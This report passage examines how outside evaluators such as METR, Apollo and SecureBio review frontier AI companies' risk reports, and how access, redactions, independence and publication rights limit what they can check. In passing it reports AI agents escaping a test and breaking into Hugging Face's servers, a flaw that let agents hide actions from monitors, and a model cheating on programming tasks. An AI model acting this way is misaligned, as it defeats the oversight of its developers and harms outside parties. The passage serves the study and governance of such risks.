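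In an audit against an outside standard, evaluators check the company against a rule that someone else wrote. This is the only one of the four jobs in which they could find the tolerance itself too lax. If the standard were 1 in 100,000, a company that kept to its own limit of 1 in 10,000 would fail. The industry has not agreed on such a figure.

| Kind of review | Question it answers | Can it check a tolerance? |
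|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | No, but it supplies part of the risk estimate |
| Reviewing an argument | Does the evidence support the company's estimate of the risk? | Only if the reviewer also knows the tolerance |
| Checking compliance | Did the company follow its own framework? | Yes, if the framework states a tolerance |
| Auditing against an outside standard | Does the company meet a rule that others set? | Yes, and it can find the tolerance too lax if the standard sets a limit |

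The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives a narrower account of outside assessment. It lists three purposes: confirming a company's evaluations or claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the company lacks. An evaluator could do all three without knowing how much risk the company accepts.

### A proposal for full audits

The most detailed proposal for stronger outside review is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, published with dozens of colleagues in January 2026. It proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against company policies, regulations and industry best practice. It argues that publication alone cannot create justified trust, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise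 to interpret. Outsiders are also right to be sceptical when companies assess themselves.

Auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the company as a whole, since an unreleased model can do damage inside the company, and weak management can make good technical safeguards ineffective.

The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell a reader how far to rely on the result.

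| Level | Access and trust | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information; heavy reliance on what the company provides | Findings mainly about a particular system | The best of existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement of risk across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
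| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions left unchecked | Stronger conclusions about systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Ruling out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and records of management decisions, and might also interview staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to show auditors even under those conditions.

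Management records are especially useful for checking a tolerance. Executives could raise a secret limit after seeing an awkward result, as the previous section described. An auditor could catch this with dated board minutes, but not with the final risk report alone. At the two levels that are feasible, though, a company that falsified its minutes might still escape detection.

The public would receive a report with a standard structure, covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company and auditor could redact or summarise this version, but directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and would lapse when they stopped being true. In the worked example, a finding that safeguards reduce risk 200-fold ought to lapse when the company replaces its filters.

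An auditor could tell the public that a model is within the company's risk tolerance without revealing the tolerance. That would be good evidence that the company keeps its word. It would not show whether the tolerance is strict, because a company that tolerates a 1 in 10 chance of disaster could pass the same audit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best record so far of what confidential review achieves. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of the report with and without redactions, a critique by its own stress-testing team, samples of unredacted test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed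 a capability threshold.

METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the argument depended on. It followed up in writing and in interviews, asking, among other things, how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

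It assessed the redactions by four tests:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons for removing it;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency;
- whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR judged them justified on balance, because the details would plausibly help competitors and would add little to transparency or safety. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. METR asked for a summary of the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than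 an earlier model, and Anthropic added some of this to the public text.

Readers can see that a passage is missing, but they need an outside evaluator who has read it to tell them whether it matters.

The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR still thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would detect misaligned behaviour, but agreed that the risk was low. Since Anthropic had not given a numerical limit, METR was agreeing only with a verbal description of the risk, and could not have said whether the model met a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

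METR (2026) again had an unredacted text when it reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Its next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the section making this argument did not adequately support it.

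Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. METR prepared a second version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for the corrections Anthropic planned, but reached the same verdict.

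METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

The May review is good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass a company that gives it access. It also distinguishes whether a model is within a risk tolerance from whether its developer has shown that it is, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would lose. A developer that has not shown this has no good reason to expect its next model to be within the tolerance, even if the current one is.

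The October 2026 review covered the misalignment section, in which Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

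A reviewer with so little information can find gaps in an argument but can do little to check its factual claims. The 2025 review was stronger in this respect, although it covered less capable models. When METR is said to have "reviewed" a risk report, the first thing to check is therefore what information METR had access to.

### One procedure for four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It looked at how each company used AI internally, whether or not a release was coming. The disclosure procedure had four steps:

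1. Each company gave METR access to internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned date, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

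The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR controlled the conclusions, though the companies decided which facts about themselves could be published. The same arrangement would work well for risk tolerances. METR could tell a company privately that its estimated risk exceeded its tolerance, and report publicly how many of the four companies were over their limits without naming them or disclosing the limits.

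METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". It mentioned redactions only when it subjectively judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. One commenter on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

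The right to leave silently can also make a weakness look rarer than it is. Suppose ten companies enter such a process, three of them have a serious weakness, and two of those three withdraw. The public report would then cover eight companies and find a weakness in one. Readers would think the problem affected 1 company in 8, when the true figure was 3 in 10. The evaluator could correct much of this impression by publishing the list of companies that started.

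Letting companies exit silently had a purpose in a pilot, since some might not have joined otherwise. That reason weakens as outside assessment becomes normal, and it does not apply where the law requires companies to take part.

### Control over the reviewer and the evidence

In most of these arrangements, the company being reviewed chooses the reviewer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts consider evaluators' independence a concern for this reason. A company can get a lenient review even from an honest reviewer by choosing a firm that lacks the relevant expertise or needs the work.

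Someone else inside the company could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but thezvi noted that it had not done so and thought it should next time. A reviewer the trust appointed would at least not owe the job to the executives who approved the report.

The company also supplies the evidence, so a reviewer who reads only what it sends may never learn what it left out. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to that of employees, can look for missing evidence themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent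 evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Even METR does not have access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. If executives discussed the limit on acceptable risk mainly in privileged exchanges with their lawyers, an embedded evaluator might see every test result and never learn that limit. Giving evaluators the company's tolerance in writing at the start would be simpler.

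This kind of access also depends on the company continuing to grant it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access is still a matter of company policy while legal requirements for audits slowly take shape. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Even with excellent access, an evaluator may be unable to share what it learned. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

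Companies also worry that embedded staff could take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it hard to repeat METR's assessment of four companies with the same team.

An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses. To limit the damage from leaks, METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and information at the strictest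 level is withheld even from other staff (METR, 2026).

None of this gives a company much reason to withhold its tolerance from an evaluator that it already trusts with far more dangerous material.

### Rules on evaluator independence

Evaluators can be too close to a company through money, careers or friendship. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets much of this standard. It runs on donations and takes no money from the AI companies, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments. But the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could make METR's other work harder by withdrawing this help.

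It is harder to keep reviewers' careers separate from the companies they review. During the 11-week assessment, Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's co-authors, who declined it. No METR employee held Anthropic equity at the time. Mother Jones reports that METR has since changed its policy so that staff who receive such an offer must withdraw from the project. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board.

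*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and his colleagues, proposes stricter rules. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, contracts would use standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Under METR's new rule, withdrawing from a project deals with a conflict only once an offer has arrived, but an evaluator who hopes for an offer has a reason to be agreeable long before then. A waiting period of a year or two would leave her with much less to gain.

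They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government approval of its standards would give it legitimacy.

Evaluators have begun to write common rules. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. If enough evaluators insist on these conditions, a company that dislikes one evaluator's terms cannot simply hire another that asks for less. Governments are also working on evaluators' methods. In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of public AI institutes whose members include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. NAAIMES (2026) calls such evaluators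 crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

### A reviewer without a limit to apply

Even a fully independent evaluator may have no standard to measure a company against. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is that humans lose control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too general to prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them.

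Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, and outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help develop standards. Outsiders could also judge whether an evaluator investigated well or was too friendly to the company, which they can't do if it publishes only its overall verdict.

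This conflicts with Anthropic's view that evaluators should see what the public cannot and report evidence and reasoned conclusions. The disagreement is mostly about how much evidence evaluators should share. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will require some redactions, and Anthropic accepts that evaluators should share some evidence along with their conclusions.

A stated tolerance would solve part of the problem, because evaluators would only have to judge whether the risk is above or below a figure that someone else chose. Without one, two evaluators who agree that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 may still disagree about whether to call it "low", and the company can hire the one who would.

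Outside evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a company's risk is under its limit, because the range of plausible risk includes the limit. They can still reach a verdict if the company has told them how confident it must be of staying under the limit. If it promised to be 95% sure and the evaluators can't tell, it has failed to keep that promise, whatever the true risk is.

### Whether staff can speak freely

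Documents rarely record everything that employees know about a risk. An engineer may know that a test was rushed, or that managers chose the tolerance to fit a release date. Evaluators need to hear this from employees who can speak without fear of losing their jobs.

A dispute at OpenAI has made that harder to assume. In October 2026, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information.

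The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In a joint letter, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

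OpenAI replied that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out. It said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said that it tolerates good-faith mistakes, that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, and that it remains committed to embedding external assessors.

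Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published what it says the researchers did. A company is entitled to punish employees who leak secrets, including to an evaluator who has no right to them, and it may have good reasons not to describe those secrets publicly. But whoever is right, employees who don't know what the researchers were not allowed to share will probably tell the next evaluator less.

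Written rules would help both the company and the evaluator. Before a review begins, they could agree on which subjects staff may discuss and how to handle sensitive material, and the company could promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement. If the company has told the evaluator its risk tolerance, the agreement could list the tolerance as a permitted subject, so that an employee could say "we changed the limit in March" without wondering whether it was a secret.

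METR proposed in October 2026 that developers should allow evaluators to interview staff in private. Reuters, however, reported that companies were discussing a safeguard in which their own employees would watch embedded evaluators at work. Observers might prevent some leaks, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise her managers while an observer is in the room. If companies insist on observers, they should at least keep them out of the interviews.

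## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Even if employees speak openly to an evaluator, the public may never learn what they said. Evaluators usually promise confidentiality before a company shows them anything, and the terms determine how much control the company has over what they publish. Under one contract seen by Reuters, an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, but few of those firms are expected to tell the public whether the company is dangerous.

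### From full approval to editorial freedom

Publication terms range from company approval of every word to complete freedom for the evaluator.

| Terms | What a favourable report tells a reader | What silence tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves the whole text | The company accepted this wording, and may have softened it | A bad sign if the public knows a review took place, otherwise very little |
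| The company can block the report but not edit it | The verdict is the evaluator's own | The same |
| The company can redact any non-public information | The verdict is the evaluator's own, but readers may be unable to check it | The evaluator is late or chose not to publish |
| The company can redact only listed categories, such as trade secrets | The same, with more of the evidence visible | The same |
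| The evaluator has full editorial freedom | The evaluator chose both the verdict and the evidence | The same |

The terms on which an evaluator publishes can affect how reliable a favourable report is. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models exceed their developers' risk tolerance, and an evaluator judges correctly 90% of the time whether a model does. If she can publish freely, a model with a favourable report has a 2.7% chance of being over the limit (0.02 ÷ 0.74). The chance is the same if the company can block her report but not change it, because any favourable report that appears is still her honest opinion. But if the company can negotiate the wording and turns half of her unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones, the chance rises to 12.6%.

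A company's power to block reports mainly affects what readers can infer when no report appears. Suppose readers initially assume a 20% chance that a model is over the limit, and the company blocks every unfavourable report. If the public knows that a review took place and no report appears, the chance rises to 69%. If only one model in ten is reviewed and nobody announces which, the absence of a report raises the chance only to 21%. An evaluator who cannot prevent a veto should therefore at least insist on announcing the review when it begins.

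### Five redactions in March 2026

Anthropic had the power to block METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the model Claude Opus 4.6. It could also redact sensitive information from the review. But it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

METR received Anthropic's unredacted report on 11 February and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR reviewed the new version in March. METR used the same four tests as in 2025 to judge the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text.

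| Test | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification: are the stated reasons right? | Mostly. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for one. One of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the fifth also concerned operational security |
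| Balance: do the company's interests outweigh the public's? | Yes for all five, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: did the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Readers could check much of METR's criticism against public documents. For example, Anthropic's case that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could be made to do so within three months. METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's published description of the model, five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers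 after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that they had felt pressure to do so.

METR also relied on weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident, and said it would otherwise have been less confident. The hidden passages mattered little partly because so much other evidence was available.

There was a larger gap outside the redactions. METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points, and some of the answers changed its ratings. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for anything that rewarded seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had checked those for obvious problems. This and other details about the scan led METR to downgrade one of its objections from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed errors in a test of whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious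 side task. The model was probably worse at this than reported, which slightly reassured METR, but the errors also made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

METR was able to publish these facts. In another case, it withdrew an objection because Anthropic had explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. METR did not publish the explanation, so readers cannot see why it was satisfied.

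METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have included such information in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) has the same gap. It covered a part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that had no redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. The four tests apply only to passages that a company writes and then removes, so a company can do well on them by writing less.

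Anthropic barely used its control over METR's text. METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and said this removed nothing important to its main conclusions. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions of Anthropic's report and recommended the earlier review, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Anthropic's revisions had led METR to drop two significant and six minor objections, so readers who saw only the later review would have thought Anthropic's first version was better than it was.

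One objection in the review was that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be a sign of dangerous goals. Without such a limit, METR could report, for instance, that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, but could not say whether that was too often.

### The November assessment of AI research

Redaction mattered much more when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text. METR wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

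Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a forecast for a future model, staff surveys, and records of how much code its teams produced. METR also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. Even METR's detailed description of the data it had seen was redacted and replaced with a summary, according to the published text quoted by thezvi.

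METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Progress that used to take 24 months would take 12 months at double speed, about 18 at 1.3 times, and 8 at 3 times.

The clearest public support for this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. Employees using the most capable internal model said on average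 that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found such reports hard to interpret. A twelvefold gain in each person's work would be hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in overall progress unless something else was slowing the research.

METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would take effect within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Readers therefore cannot see why METR changed its mind on the point that matters most for whether progress will speed up further.

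METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

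METR did not present the result as a normal scientific report, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. That judgement was difficult because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The translation on uncutnews.ch adds that people at METR disagreed, and that the estimate of a doubling reflects the view of most staff on the project. Another competent team might have read the same evidence differently.

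METR published its criticisms of the August Risk Report despite the redactions. One criticism was that the public version understated the acceleration, which nobody outside Anthropic could have established from the public text alone. If Anthropic had held the right to approve METR's whole text, readers could not have been sure of seeing such a finding.

### McCandlish's defence and the critics

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly as a way to avoid speeding up rivals, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reprints, he said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons. He also said that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently, and that he agreed with many of them.

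McCandlish's argument applies better to research methods than to evidence of how fast progress is, but the public cannot tell how much of the hidden material is methods and how much is evidence. He is not a neutral judge of that, because he is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The responsible scaling officer normally approves the company's risk reports alongside the chief executive.

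Not every critic of these redactions thought Anthropic should have published everything. The blogger thezvi wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if there would otherwise be no report. Agreeing with the journalist Kelsey Piper, thezvi said Congress should subpoena the full text and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would address McCandlish's worry about competitors better than full publication would, as long as Congress kept the text secret. It would also give readers some assurance that someone besides METR, with no reason to protect Anthropic, had examined the evidence.

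Ajeya Cotra of METR had made a broader objection to hidden evidence in September, before the assessment was finished. She argued that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust them to judge hard scientific questions correctly. She cited METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as a model. The investigators withheld their code and the prompts they gave to AI models, but published enough evidence that, in Cotra's view, a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November assessment did not give readers enough evidence to do this.

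Cotra allows for some redactions, so McCandlish would have to show that the missing evidence would help rivals substantially. He may well be right, but he is asking the public to take that claim on trust too.

### Influence that leaves no black bars

Companies can affect a report without redacting it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted non-public information.

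The two organisations stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator who worries about future access may soften a sentence before the company sees it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

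The terms were stricter when METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

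OpenAI had a good reason for secrecy here, since the evaluators had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, although the evaluators had not verified this. But the flaw did not justify hiding that OpenAI had removed something, because a note saying so would not help an agent or an attacker. Without the note, a reader cannot tell whether a missing detail was unimportant, too dangerous to print, or embarrassing.

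By contrast, METR could state in its report on the four companies earlier in 2026 that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. That statement reveals no secrets, and it means readers can give the rest of the report more weight.

### Negotiations in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have editorial independence. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

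In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. A third person said disputes arise when the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk is also information a company considers vital intellectual property.

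Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether major redactions had been made. The evaluators of its monitoring system had not had the right to disclose this.

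METR's proposal of 14 October called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters because a company may replace a model before a delayed report appears. On 15 October, Anthropic described three tiers of access, which Reuters summarised.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
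| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In the third tier, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted information. These terms are better than those of the November assessment, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. McCandlish said that the assessment began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions do not show how the new terms will work. How well they work will depend on how narrowly Anthropic defines redactions when it next has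 valuable information to withhold.

The first tier is harder to defend. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and some details on that subject are too dangerous to publish. But Anthropic could protect those details with a right to redact them. A right to approve the whole review also lets it block a finding that its safeguards are weak. Anthropic's explanation is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work. That is a good reason to correct their mistakes before publication, but not to veto their conclusions. SecureBio was also not entirely new, since it had already published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report.

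Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after the review. A good first review ought to earn more trust, but the prospect of more access and rights also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic could remove that incentive by promising in advance to expand SecureBio's rights after a fixed number of competent reviews, whatever their findings.

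OpenAI announced its own agreements with four assessors on 16 November. A six-person team from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months at the company and publish two reports on whether models might covertly work against their developers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

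Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers raised the company's risk tolerance in March, after seeing a test result. Apollo could publish this if it found dated minutes supporting it. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence least likely to appear in documents.

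Transluce, another of the four, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its report does not mention a problem with such a model, readers cannot infer anything from that.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of each team and chooses which staff they can speak to. The article discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. But thezvi also concludes that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, and that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Both thezvi and the policy advocate Nathan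 Calvin still consider the projects a worthwhile first step.

These limits matter more than the redaction rules for checking a risk tolerance. If the agreed scope never included the company's tolerance, an assessor cannot publish a comparison between it and the model's risk, even with complete editorial freedom.

### Whether a warning can replace the evidence

An evaluator's right to say that a redaction was material does not replace the missing evidence. The right is most useful when the evaluator says that nothing important is missing, as METR did in March, because readers can then treat the public text as roughly complete and examine the argument. When an evaluator says that most of the best evidence is missing, as METR did in November, readers learn how much they are relying on the evaluator, but they still cannot tell whether that reliance is justified.

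In the illustration at the start of this section, a favourable report left a 2.7% chance that the model was over its limit, assuming that the evaluator was right 90% of the time. If she were right only 70% of the time, the chance would be 9.7%. Other experts could judge how reliable she is by checking her evidence for mistakes, but a note about material redactions gives them almost no basis for that judgement.

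The right still deters redaction to some extent. A company that wants a reassuring report has reason to redact less if each important redaction makes the report less reassuring. The deterrent is weaker when the report is alarming, since the company may be content for readers to doubt it. In November, the missing evidence made it easier to dismiss the finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, even though METR had found that evidence more informative than what it could publish.

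Evaluators could make such warnings more useful by saying what they would have concluded from the public evidence alone, and whether the hidden evidence raised or lowered their estimate. For example, they could write, "The public evidence suggests 1.9, and the rest made us think the true figure is higher," which would reveal very little about algorithms. A second team with the same access could also write its own estimate before seeing the first team's. If both estimates were about 2, readers would have more reason to trust the figure. If one was 1.3 and the other 3, they would know how much depended on judgement.

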